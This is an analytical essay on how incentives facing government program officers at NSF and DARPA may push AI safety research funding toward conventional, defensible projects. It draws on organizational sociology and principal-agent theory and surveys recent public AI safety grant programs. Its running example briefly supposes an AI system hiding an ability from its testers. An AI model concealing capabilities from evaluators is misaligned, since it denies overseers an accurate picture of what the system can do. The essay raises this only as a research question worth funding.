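# Program officer incentives and goal displacement in public AI safety research funding

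## What does a program officer do, and what is goal displacement?

Several governments fund research on AI safety, the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Program officers oversee much of this money. They are the agency officials who run funding programs and recommend which proposals to fund. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research in most fields of science and engineering, calls them program directors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk technology, calls them program managers.

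In the sociology of organizations, goal displacement means that an organization's procedures, measures or own survival replace its stated purpose without a decision to change that purpose. People who suspect it in AI safety funding have four pressures in mind: officers must spend their budgets on time, have reasons to spread awards around, have to show countable results, and may prefer not to tell politicians that AI could end the human race. Any of these might tilt a program toward defensible projects, whose selection an official can justify by accepted standards even if they fail. How much the pressures matter depends on how much an officer controls, which an ordinary NSF grant can illustrate.

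### One proposal at NSF

Program officers begin to shape a program's portfolio, the whole set of projects it funds, before anyone applies. They draft the solicitation, the published call that sets out what the program will fund and how reviewers will judge proposals, and researchers write to fit it. Suppose a computer scientist wants to study whether an AI system can hide an ability from the people testing it. If the solicitation asks for more reliable image recognition, her idea won't qualify unless she presents it as something else. Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a solicitation may add other criteria.

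Program officers also seek out applicants. In *Program Officers at the National Science Foundation*, Bott (1988) described the Biological Instrumentation Program, which bought expensive equipment for biologists. He worked there while observing it. The program's director advertised it through press releases and letters to scientists, and relied on panel members to tell colleagues at their home institutions about it.

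When the proposal arrives, an officer checks that it is complete and can return it without review if it breaks the rules. The officer may also have to settle which program should take it. The director whom Bott watched spent much of his time agreeing with colleagues on this and on whether two programs should split the cost. NSF now sorts its computing programs into thematic sections, and a study of hidden abilities could plausibly go to either "Computing and AI Foundations" or "Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems", where it would compete with different proposals.

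The next step is merit review, in which mainly outside experts assess the proposal. The officer bases a recommendation on this review. NSF has long told applicants that the officer reads the proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside reviewers. (In December 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) set the minimum at two reviewers.) Applicants may suggest reviewers or ask NSF to avoid some, but the officer chooses. The guidelines call for a mix of specialist and general knowledge, and for balance in age, region and type of institution, but they still leave the officer a good deal of choice. For example, a specialist in the statistics of image classifiers and a specialist in the loss of human control over AI are both qualified to read the proposal about hidden abilities, and they may well disagree about whether its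 research question is a real one.

The number of proposals limits how much thought each decision can get. In its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals in a year and make more than 12,900 awards, with advice from about 50,000 scientists and engineers.

Most of what is known about panel meetings comes from people who attended them, including Bott, who sat through two. The reviewer whom the program director thought most competent spoke first, followed by the other readers and then everyone else. The officer stood at an easel divided into blocks from highest to lowest priority and wrote each applicant's name where the discussion seemed to place it. Panelists knew that only the top quarter, and maybe part of the next, would get money. Afterwards the officer turned the easel sheet into a typed priority list. Bott found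 that the panel's ranking was always the basis for the funding decisions, and that officers changed only two or three placements, because of facts that came in late.

The director had more influence than that evidence suggests, because he had picked the panelists, split them into sub-panels by field and drawn up the categories on the easel, which set the terms for their ranking. Bott also described a case, invented to protect confidentiality, in which an officer overturns a ranking. A late review casts doubt on the equipment in a highly rated proposal. The officer phones an industry contact and then the applicant, gets no good answer, and moves the proposal to the decline pile, knowing that other good proposals are just below the cutoff. She has the panel summary rewritten and throws the old one away. Bott called this unusual, but it shows why a file of reviews is an imperfect record of who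 decided what. The thesis covers one program, nearly forty years ago, and that program funded instruments, which are unusual because nobody can buy part of one. It is therefore better evidence about where officers have discretion than about how often they use it.

After reading the reviews, the officer makes a recommendation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have described NSF's peer reviews as advisory. An older NSF account of the process lists other factors the officer weighs: different approaches to an important question, the chance of a transformational advance "with perhaps high risk", the need to build capacity in a new area, special program objectives, and the projects NSF already funds. These factors give the officer wide latitude to back an unusual proposal over a safer one with better scores, or to do the reverse. The officer can also suggest a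 smaller budget, and a cut of 10% or more should come with a matching cut in the scope of the work.

Until recently the recommendation went to a division director, who headed a group of related programs. Mervis (2025), in *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*, quoted a former staff member as saying that "their main job is to concur on grant recommendations." For all but the biggest grants, the director's agreement was the last scientific approval. Bott thought it a weak check, because superiors seldom had the knowledge and time to reopen a decision. A program officer has no authority to promise funding. Once the science is approved, a grants officer reviews the business side and makes the obligation, the legal commitment of appropriated money to an award, which must happen before the money expires.

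NSF has since changed the upper part of this chain by replacing its divisions with sections. It also made the career officials who head each directorate responsible for grant decisions (American Educational Research Association, *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*, 2026). Rotators, who are working scientists on temporary appointments, used to hold many of the senior posts. In October 2024, they were 18 of the 36 division directors (Zhang, *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, 2026), and NSF planned to reduce their number across the agency from nearly 400 to about 70. This may affect incentives, because career officials stay to answer for the program, whereas rotators return to a laboratory after a few years.

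An executive order of August 2025 also requires political appointees or their designees to approve new grants. *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the order forbids agencies to treat peer review as "de facto binding". NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) accordingly kept a final signature for the agency's chief science officer. It is unclear how much of this will last. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarized a draft rulebook that would send funding recommendations through senior-leadership review. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported that in November NSF walked back a plan to match its grantmaking to a proposal from the White House budget office. The 2024 guide remains in force, with supplements, until a replacement that NSF (2026) expects in early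 2027. Under all these versions, the officer still makes the recommendation but now has to write it for more readers, including political appointees or their designees.

In the last step, the computer scientist files reports on her project, and her officer reads them. The reporting system now automatically fills in journal articles, conference papers, datasets and workshop reports, as the University of Utah told its researchers. These outputs are countable, but there is no comparable count of accidents that the research made less likely. When the officer accounts for the program to superiors, the officer can easily cite the papers but has to argue for any safety benefit.

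Program officers are also the subject of reports. In its 1986 annual report, NSF praised the director in Bott's study for a large increase in jointly supported awards. He went on to lead a new division, and the money he was responsible for rose from about $15 million to about $42 million. He may have deserved all of this, but the things his superiors could see and praise were growth, cooperation between programs, and the number of awards.

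### Professionals inside an organization

The best-known early research on NSF officers, by Stephen Cole, Leonard Rubin and Jonathan Cole for the National Academy of Sciences in the late 1970s, focused on funding decisions, including whether eminent applicants got better treatment. Bott objected that this research treated the officer as an autonomous professional who reads proposals and picks the good ones. In the program Bott observed, the director could do a great deal, but only if others cooperated. He depended on other officers for reviewers and shared funds, on panelists for legitimacy, on superiors for budget and on staff for time.

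Goal displacement requires program officers whose decisions depend on more than their scientific judgment. If they relied on that judgment alone, a conventional portfolio would simply reflect conventional judgment, and organizational theory would have little to explain. Bott gives reason to think officers' decisions do depend on more than that, though he was studying power and did not ask whether the program had lost sight of its purpose.

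The National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) called program directors essential and recommended that NSF empower them to decide awards and build portfolios. The board, which governed NSF until the White House dismissed its members in April 2026, also wanted the agency to document how it builds and manages its portfolio above the program level. Without that, every officer could fund a sensible set of projects and the agency could still leave out something important without anyone having decided to.

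A DARPA program manager designs a program before inviting proposals. Managers serve limited terms, usually three to five years, and are expected to bring an idea. To win approval from the agency's leaders, they answer a standard set of questions: what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, what it will cost, and what tests will show progress midway and at the end. Once the program is approved, the manager publishes a call for proposals, chooses teams that fit the design, sets milestones, and stops paying teams that miss them. Reviewers advise on how well each proposal fits the program, but their scores alone do not produce a ranked list for funding.

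This gives a DARPA manager more room to back a minority view of AI risk, since one convinced director can be enough. But the manager still faces pressure to find something measurable from the start, because midterm and final tests must be named before the program begins. An NSF officer can fund a vague but interesting question and wait. An MIT project that NSF supported from 2012 set out to compare the two agencies on this point. Its abstract, in the grants database Grantome, describes the program manager's decision-making autonomy, and the way superiors direct it, as a likely influence on what research gets done. The abstract is a plan of work, so it supports asking the question but isn't evidence for any particular answer.

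### Where the idea of goal displacement comes from

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, described the classic case of goal displacement in 1911. He studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, who had organized to transform society. A mass party needs offices, newspapers, funds and paid officials. The officials come to depend on the party for their living and standing, and a bold move might provoke a police crackdown or frighten away members. So leaders grow careful. They still make revolutionary speeches, but they protect the organization first, and it becomes an end in itself instead of a means. The sociologist S. D. Clark later found something similar in the Salvation Army in Canada, which gave up evangelical work in places where local supporters could not pay for a chapter.

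In 1940, the American sociologist Robert Merton moved the argument from leaders to ordinary officials. A bureaucracy works only if its members behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it with seniority, salary steps and pensions. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and in Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." This causes trouble in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed.

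Merton's officials need not be lazy or cynical to lose sight of a rule's purpose. The rule usually serves that purpose, and officials who follow it reliably are useful but slow to notice exceptions. The same could happen in merit review. Asking several experts is a good way to find sound science in a settled discipline. But when a discipline is new and its experts disagree about what the problem is, an officer who insists on strong agreement among reviewers may defeat the purpose of the review by following the procedure.

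Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority argued that pressure from outside an organization can also displace its goals. Congress created the authority in 1933 to develop a poor region with dams, power and better farming. To survive among suspicious local interests, the authority handed its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to ward off a threat. The arrangement later changed the authority's aims without any announcement. The authority retreated from its policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs in public hands, and it sided with its new partners against federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers.

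None of this makes displacement inevitable, and later sociologists of social movements denied that growing caution was an iron law. Displacement can also be partial, as Finney and McGranahan (1972) found for operating goals in *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor Peoples' Cooperative Farm*. They saw it as an adaptation to uncertain surroundings. To help distinguish one funding program from another, a theory needs to indicate where displacement happens most easily, rather than predict it everywhere.

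Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, argued that displacement happens most easily when the goal is intangible. Members cannot work out from such a goal what to do or how much progress they have made. They turn instead to things they can do and see, like holding meetings, enrolling members or raising money, and these gradually replace the goal. Tangible goals are harder to displace. The American charity now called the March of Dimes raised money to defeat polio, and after the vaccine arrived in 1955 everybody could see that the disease was going away, so the charity could hardly have kept treating its fundraising dances as success.

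### Why "make advanced AI safe" is an intangible goal

Some AI safety research concerns existential risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The second outcome includes a world in which people survive but have lost control of their future for good. Catastrophic-risk research is broader and aims to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control, whether or not humanity could recover from them.

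A program officer judging a three-year AI safety grant will know how many papers it produced, but usually not whether it made advanced AI any safer. If no catastrophe occurs in the next twenty years, the research may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. An existential catastrophe would show that the danger was real, but nobody would be in a position to use the lesson. Smaller accidents give some feedback, and people can test current systems for dangerous behavior, but researchers don't yet know how far those test results apply to more powerful systems. Researchers also disagree about what "safe" requires. Some take it to mean that a system performs reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and others that it will not work against the people who run it.

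Basic science already has part of this problem. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, found no widely accepted, rigorous way to measure the quality of scientific output, and thought NSF's incentives favor overly conservative research. In AI safety, even excellent science may also fail to serve the program's purpose.

A vague goal can be useful to those who set it. Kerr (1975), an essay on systems that reward the wrong behavior, repeated the observation that official goals are "purposely vague and general". A legislature can agree on "safe AI" because the phrase leaves the hard choices to someone else, who in a grant program is often the program officer. Kerr mainly argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and do those, often to the near exclusion of the rest. So an official who has to turn "safe" into a list of awards will look at what superiors notice.

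A measurable project can still serve the intangible goal. A proof that a controller keeps an aircraft within safe limits, for example, is tangible, and it may be a step toward methods that work on far more capable systems. An intangible goal makes displacement possible, but deciding whether it has happened requires evidence.

### A test for displacement

Several other things can lead a program to fund work that its founders did not have in mind. One is an open change of goal. When polio receded, the March of Dimes announced that it would turn to birth defects, and its donors could decide whether to keep giving. The 2025 executive order was also an open change, since the president published a decision that grants should follow presidential priorities. An officer who then funds different research is carrying out a new goal.

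Capture by an interest group is harder to distinguish from goal displacement. In a captured program, outsiders use their influence over appointments, information or political support to direct the money to their own ends. It would be capture if AI companies got an agency to pay for tests they wanted anyway. In goal displacement, the program shifts because of what the organization rewards in its own people, and the shift may benefit no outsider. Selznick's case involves both, since the authority gave way to protect itself and the larger farmers benefited. Such mixed cases are probably common, and it helps to ask whether the shift would have happened without the outsiders.

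Goal displacement also differs from simple error. Officers may sincerely believe that more robust image classifiers are the best way to get to safe advanced AI. If they are wrong, better arguments should change their minds, and their mistakes should not all favor whatever is easiest to defend. Displacement, by contrast, would persist among officers who privately know better.

Anyone who claims goal displacement therefore has to show three things, each harder to establish than it looks: a stated goal, an observed shift away from it, and an internal incentive that explains the shift.

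Goal displacement requires a goal that the program adopted in a law, a budget request or a solicitation. NSF's mission includes promoting the progress of science, and almost any competent computer science research serves that mission. So if a program's official documents never mentioned catastrophic risk, funding other research is not goal displacement.

Evidence of a shift needs a point of comparison. A list of conventional awards is weak evidence if only conventional proposals came in, and much stronger if officers declined unconventional ones that reviewers rated about as highly. This will remain hard to check because most programs keep declined proposals confidential. Finally, the incentive must come from inside the agency, and it should predict something specific about the shift, such as its timing or the kind of project that gains funding. Otherwise it is only an explanation fitted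 to the shift afterwards. Officials need not intend the shift or even notice it.

A survey of NSF staff found a pattern that resembles goal displacement but does not establish it. NSF requires full consideration of both intellectual merit and broader impacts, and treats neither as sufficient alone. Yet the National Science Board found that 61% of staff respondents gave more weight to intellectual merit, while only 5% gave more to broader impacts. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, against 53% for broader impacts. Staff thus favored the more tangible criterion, much as Warner and Havens would expect. But full consideration need not mean equal weight, and staff may have relied more on intellectual merit simply because they understood it better. The figures do not show that anyone's budget, promotion or reputation depended on favoring it.

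## Why might a capable official prefer the defensible project?

In Merton's account, officials come to value rules for their own sake. Economists have described another way for an organization to drift from its purpose, in which officials still care about that purpose but put their effort where somebody will notice it.

### Two tasks and one measure

The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employer who wants an employee to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

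In the formal version, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school sees only a test score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck. It pays her αx + β, which is a fixed salary β plus α for each point. Her effort has a personal cost, C(t₁, t₂). She adds effort on basic skills until the next unit costs her α. She stops adding effort on higher-order thinking as soon as the next unit would cost her anything, because the school doesn't pay for it. She still teaches some of it because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their work up to a point.

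Usually the two tasks compete, because an hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. A higher α then raises t₁ and lowers t₂. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best reward for the school to offer is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from one more unit of each kind of teaching. C with two subscripts is how fast the cost of extra effort on one task rises as the teacher does more of that task or of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching the school loses for each extra unit of basic teaching, so the numerator is the net gain from raising test scores. The denominator shrinks the reward when scores are noisy (large σ²), the teacher dislikes risk (large r), or she responds little to pay (large final bracket).

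Suppose, for illustration, that B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3, and each extra unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of the other kind. The numerator is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so any positive reward for test scores does harm, even though the school wants good scores. If the teacher cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it, any positive reward draws all her paid effort to the test. A school that needs both kinds of teaching should then set α to zero and pay a fixed salary.

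Nobody can measure how well a program officer finds projects that would make advanced AI safer, but it is easy to measure whether the officer funds projects that produce papers, datasets and trained students. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not write about grant budgets, but their case in which effort on one task takes away from another fits a budget well, since a dollar spent on one project is not available for another. A small reward for countable results could therefore move a lot of money toward the projects that produce them.

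Whether that matters depends on how much the two tasks compete. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the measurable task should then be rewarded more strongly. Some AI safety research may be like this. A project on the reliability of image classifiers might train the people who later work out how to detect hidden abilities in more powerful systems, so an officer who favors projects likely to produce papers would also serve the mission. People who doubt that conventional research leads to safer advanced AI will worry much more about the officer's incentives than people who think it does.

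Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage, and most government officials already do. If salary were the only reward, the agency would have solved the problem. The model applies to program officers only if they have other rewards that depend on what superiors can see, such as promotion, a larger program or a good reputation with superiors.

### What superiors can see

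The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government work into four types by whether anyone can observe its outputs (what the staff do and produce) and its outcomes (the effects on society). *Social Sector Productivity* (Tavich, 2017) applies these types to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development.

| Type of task | Observable outputs? | Observable outcomes? | Tavich's example |
|---|---|---|---|
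| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Giving policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people toward employment |
| Coping | No | No | Care and protection social work |

An AI safety grant program looks procedural. Superiors can see the solicitation, the reviews, the awards and the papers, but not whether advanced AI has become any safer. The fit isn't perfect, because a DARPA program that ends with a test does have an observable outcome, though Tavich would call it an intermediate one. Part of any officer's job is also closer to coping, since nobody can easily observe why she trusted one reviewer over another. Tavich had similar difficulty classifying tasks that fit more than one type, and noted that Wilson had said to use the types "with caution".

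When superiors can see the work but not its effects, they are likely to supervise the work. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) makes this argument about the police. A police chief has only partial influence over a city's crime rate, so people look for substitute measures. These "almost always turn out to be process measures", such as response times and arrest rates, which may have no relation to public order. Wilson drew on long acquaintance with police departments and gave no data. Grant programs have equivalent measures in the number of reviews per proposal and the time taken to reach a decision.

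His remedy was to measure something smaller. The police could record the state of one neighborhood before and after trying something there. A safety program could likewise ask whether a grant enabled outside testers to find a hidden ability they had missed. This would be a better measure than papers, but the officer would have to decide in advance which small improvements matter, and researchers disagree about that.

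Superiors also see some mistakes more easily than others. An officer can err by funding a project that fails or by declining one that would have succeeded. The failed project leaves a record of the award, the amount and who recommended it. A declined proposal that would have led to a breakthrough goes into the same confidential file as the hopeless ones, and usually nobody, including the officer, learns that it would have succeeded. So the officer can expect more blame for a bad award than for a missed opportunity, even if the missed opportunity did the public far more harm.

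*Unraveling Red Tape*, Barzelay's review of Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, remarks that few people like to work where others second-guess every action and treat "every controversial decision" as malfeasance. Science agencies have faced such criticism too. From 1975 to 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly Golden Fleece Award for wasteful federal spending, and the first went to NSF for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Proxmire objected to the question itself, whatever the researchers might find, which shows that an odd-sounding project can bring blame on an agency without failing.

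The asymmetry has limits. Few research grants fail in a way outsiders would notice, since a study that refutes its own hypothesis can still produce papers and doctorates. Missed breakthroughs also sometimes come to light. After Katalin Karikó shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine for work behind the mRNA vaccines, journalists retold how funders had repeatedly rejected her grant applications. But the journalists mostly blamed the funding system, and the story seems unlikely to have hurt any particular official.

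### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, an officer has money for one more project. The conventional project has a 90% chance of producing a result she can report and an expected mission value (its average contribution to making AI safe) of 1. The unconventional project has only a 20% chance of a reportable result, but its expected mission value is 2 because success would matter much more.

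Suppose that a reportable result raises the officer's standing by 1 and a failure lowers it by 0.5. The expected change in her standing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for the conventional project and 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 for the unconventional one. An officer who thinks only of her standing picks the conventional project, and the public gets half the expected value it would have had from the unconventional one.

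Suppose she also cares about the mission, and gives each unit of mission value a weight of w. The conventional project is then worth 0.85 + w to her and the unconventional one −0.2 + 2w, so she switches to the unconventional project only if w is above 1.05. One unit of mission value has to matter to her slightly more than the credit for one reportable result. With a w of 0.9, she might care a good deal about AI safety and still choose the conventional project every time.

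The switching point is the gap between the two projects in their value to her standing, divided by the gap in their mission value. It moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Weight above which she switches |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
| Failure costs her nothing | 0.70 |
| Failure costs her 1 instead of 0.5 | 1.40 |
| The unconventional project's mission value is 5 | 0.26 |
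| Gains and losses to her standing are a tenth as large | 0.11 |

Blame accounts for only a third of the officer's incentive to choose the conventional project. Even with no penalty for failure, she needs a weight above 0.70, because the conventional project is more likely to give her something to report. An agency would therefore do better to give credit for a well-run project that found nothing than to promise to forgive failures.

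The officer's preference also depends on whether superiors judge her projects singly or as a portfolio. Ten independent projects with a 20% chance each have about an 89% chance of producing at least one reportable result. If superiors judged her by her best project, funding ten unconventional projects would be nearly as safe for her as funding a single conventional one, but she gains nothing from having a variety of projects if they add up successes and failures.

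The least realistic assumption is that the official knows how much each project contributes to the mission. In AI safety, the figures of 1 and 2 would be her own guesses, and her colleagues might well reverse them.

### Do program officers have these incentives?

Many program officers are scientists who took the job because they care about their field, and many probably have a high w. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employee on a fixed wage, with no reward attached to any one task, is indifferent about how to divide a normal day's effort and is willing to do what the employer prefers. An officer with little at stake personally would therefore pursue the mission if someone told her clearly what it was. But "safe AI" is not a clear instruction, and she may fall back on whatever her own discipline considers good work. This would produce a conventional portfolio even without career incentives.

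The incentives may be weak in any case. Wilson noted that pay and tenure vary less for public executives than for private ones, and he thought this gave public executives less reason to find out how their organizations were doing. Weak incentives would likewise give a program officer little reason to do the extra work of finding a good unconventional project, even though she would have little to lose by funding one.

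NSF's rotators, the working scientists on temporary assignment, seem to have even less at stake in how an award turns out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results* (2018) that rotators generally do the same work as permanent staff in similar posts. Most remain employees of their home institutions and serve for up to two years at first and four at most. A rotator who recommends a three-year grant halfway through a two-year assignment will be back on campus long before the final report arrives, and will get neither the +1 nor the −0.5.

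Rotators have made up a substantial part of the staff. Freyman (2022), in *Rotator Study*, counted 201 rotators and 457 comparable federal employees in fiscal year 2020, though some people in each group were not program officers.

Rotators, who return to campus after their time at the agency, have a different career to protect. GAO's *National Science Foundation Conflict of Interest Problems With Grants to Short Term Employees* (1981) described NSF's short-term program officers in the early 1980s as usually being researchers who had received NSF grants or could receive them later. Rotators also keep up their own research while at NSF, and NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) testimony described a program that they use to travel to their home institutions and attend conferences. The people whose proposals a rotator judges this year may be judging hers in three years. This gives her some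 reason not to offend the mainstream of her field, but she may also favor mainstream work because she shares the field's tastes, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell which motive is at work.

AI programs may keep more of their rotators than other programs do after the planned cut. The memo that announced the cut, NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), reserved the remaining 70 or so temporary positions for key leaders and for presidential priorities, with artificial intelligence first on the list. Zhang reported that when temporary appointments came up for renewal, NSF's leaders looked for skills "that would support administration priorities" and let go of people who were not a good match. This gives an officer a career incentive to fit current policy, but the incentive depends little on the results of her awards.

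There is some evidence that NSF has paid little attention to those results when judging its staffing. In 2018, GAO asked the agency to evaluate what rotators contributed to its programs. NSF officials said they had not fully done so, partly because rotators blend into the permanent workforce and are hard to assess separately. Freyman's study was NSF's response. She reported that rotators came from more states than before (six states had none in 2020, down from 11 in 2016), that more came from outside research universities, and that they now cost less than comparable federal staff. These were reasonable things to count, since diversity was one of NSF's stated staffing goals, but they were also easy to count. She did not compare the awards that rotators recommended with those that permanent officers recommended.

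None of this shows what goes into an individual officer's performance review. But the invented example now seems too harsh in one respect, because research outcomes probably matter much less to an officer's standing than +1 and −0.5 suggest. If they matter a tenth as much, a weight of 0.11 is enough, and most people who chose a career in science would surely meet that threshold. Officers are more likely to feel pressure over things their superiors see immediately, such as how the reviews read and whether the award looks strange.

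### The case for choices that others can check

Choosing the defensible project can serve the public as well as protect the official. Suppose the officer in the example is wrong about the unconventional project, and its expected mission value is really 0.8. Her caution then gives the public the better project. Since nobody can measure mission value in AI safety, requiring officers to justify awards by accepted standards may lead to better choices on average than letting them follow their hunches, especially if people tend to overrate ideas they find exciting.

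Officials who spend public money also have duties besides choosing the best projects. Taxpayers cannot withdraw their contributions from a program they distrust, and applicants are entitled to a fair hearing. Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, defended procedure on such grounds in his 1977 book *Red Tape*. According to the summary in the Cato Institute's *Who Will Pay the Energy Bill?*, he thought that people bring red tape on themselves because they want government to protect them from one another but also distrust government and want controls on its officials. He wrote that "one person's red tape is another's sacred protection," and he believed that anyone who abolished it would be appalled by the evils that came back.

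According to the publisher's description of *Red Tape* (Brookings), Kaufman conceded that red tape is slow and costly and many times has no measurable benefit. He was also writing about government in general, where procedures keep tainted food off the shelves. In a grant program, procedures guard against less dramatic harms, such as conflicts of interest. When GAO examined NSF's short-term program officers in 1981, it found a significant number of problem cases involving such conflicts, and decades later the agency's inspector general still saw room to improve the controls on rotators. Catastrophic-risk research is a small field in which an officer may know many of the applicants, and an officer who wanted to fund a friend could cite intuition just as an honest one would.

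Economic theory gives Kaufman some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that employers rely heavily on restricting what employees may do when performance is hard to measure. Banerjee, in *A Theory of Misgovernance*, traced red tape to the fact that governments tend to step in where markets fail and have trouble controlling their own officials. His explanation also requires that some people in government care about the public's welfare. Extensive rules are therefore poor evidence that an agency has stopped caring about its mission.

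The usual reply is that rules drive out the judgment that makes institutions work. *Bureaucracy vs. Democracy*, a Columbia University working paper, blames public failures on procedures under which "no one is free to make them work." This claim about government in general is as sweeping as Kaufman's, and neither helps much in deciding which rules a safety program should keep.

Grant procedures differ in what they screen out. A conflict-of-interest rule excludes the officer's friends, whatever they propose, and a published solicitation lets strangers apply. Neither favors conventional research. But requiring the panel to agree screens out ideas that divide experts, and in AI safety those may include some of the most important ones. An agency could relax this requirement and keep the safeguards against favoritism.

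NSF has started to try something like this with "Golden Tickets", which its acting head announced in September 2026. They let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that might not survive panel consensus. Every funded project would still have to be rigorous (Stone (2026), *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). If the project fails, the officer can point to the qualified expert who championed it. NSF's new review minimum could have the opposite effect. The agency used to require at least three reviews, with written reasons for any exception, but now requires only two, one of which may come from inside the agency. NSF made the change to save time, and it gives officers more freedom, but an officer with a single outside review has less to show a skeptical superior.

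Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also suggests separating the jobs as a remedy. They found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and attach strong rewards only to the first worker's results. For a funding agency, this would mean a separate budget for exploratory safety research, run by an officer whose superiors do not expect a steady supply of papers. Stone's plan to expand short exploratory grants, with applications of a few pages and quick decisions, does this only in part, because it separates the applications but may leave the same officer to account for both kinds of award.

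## What have public AI safety programs funded so far?

Since 2023, two programs in the United States, one in the United Kingdom and one in Canada have offered public money for AI safety research.

| Program | Planned funding | Awards | Size of each award | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20 million over 2023–24 | 11 in the first round, for $10.9 million, and more in the second | Up to $1.5 million over as much as four years | NSF program officers, after merit review |
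| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million in total | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million | AI Security Institute, with expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Catalyst Grants (Canada) | $1 million (Canadian) | 10 | $100,000 for one year | CIFAR, a research organization |
| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | Several awards planned | None listed by October 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to one year | A governing council |

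Private donors and companies have paid for part of the NSF and UK programs. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of that program's planned total. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK fund, about a fifth of its total.

### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a program solicitation, appeared in February and set proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a chatbot or a power grid controller. For each round, NSF planned up to five "Foundation" awards of at most $800,000 over three years and up to four "Synergy" awards of at most $1.5 million over four years. At those limits, each round would have cost $10 million.

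The solicitation was unusually specific. Applicants had to define end-to-end safety for their system in plain English, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked any of four required sections, and any Synergy proposal with no experiment on a real learning-enabled system. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, and projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. NSF would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain, with rigorous evidence, why those systems were safe to use in unpredictable environments.

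The computer scientist in the earlier example, who wants to know whether an AI system can hide an ability from its testers, could have applied. NSF invited methods for inspecting a trained model's internal logic to find behavior that outside testing would miss. But she would have had to state her question as a precise safety property and show how to verify it, which is much easier when the property is that a robot must not hit a wall.

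Open Philanthropy made its recommendation as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF ran the review and made the decisions, and Open Philanthropy had no vote on proposals. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation it worked with, could watch the review and read panel summaries and unsigned reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal.

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on October 31, 2023. It made 11 awards instead of the planned nine, totaling $10.9 million, or just under $1 million each on average. Six of the projects involved more than one university.

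*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes one of these projects, led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. They split a system's life into a design phase and a period of use. During design, they train the system on many varied conditions, including the worst ones they can foresee. In use, the system has to recognize situations outside its training, then balance staying safe against learning about them. The data it collects go into the next round of design.

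The team also looks for a way to measure which data matter most for safety. Matni's example was a four-legged robot, which learns far more from slipping on oil than from walking on flat ground. The team planned to test its methods on such a robot in a search-and-rescue exercise but wanted them to work for many kinds of systems.

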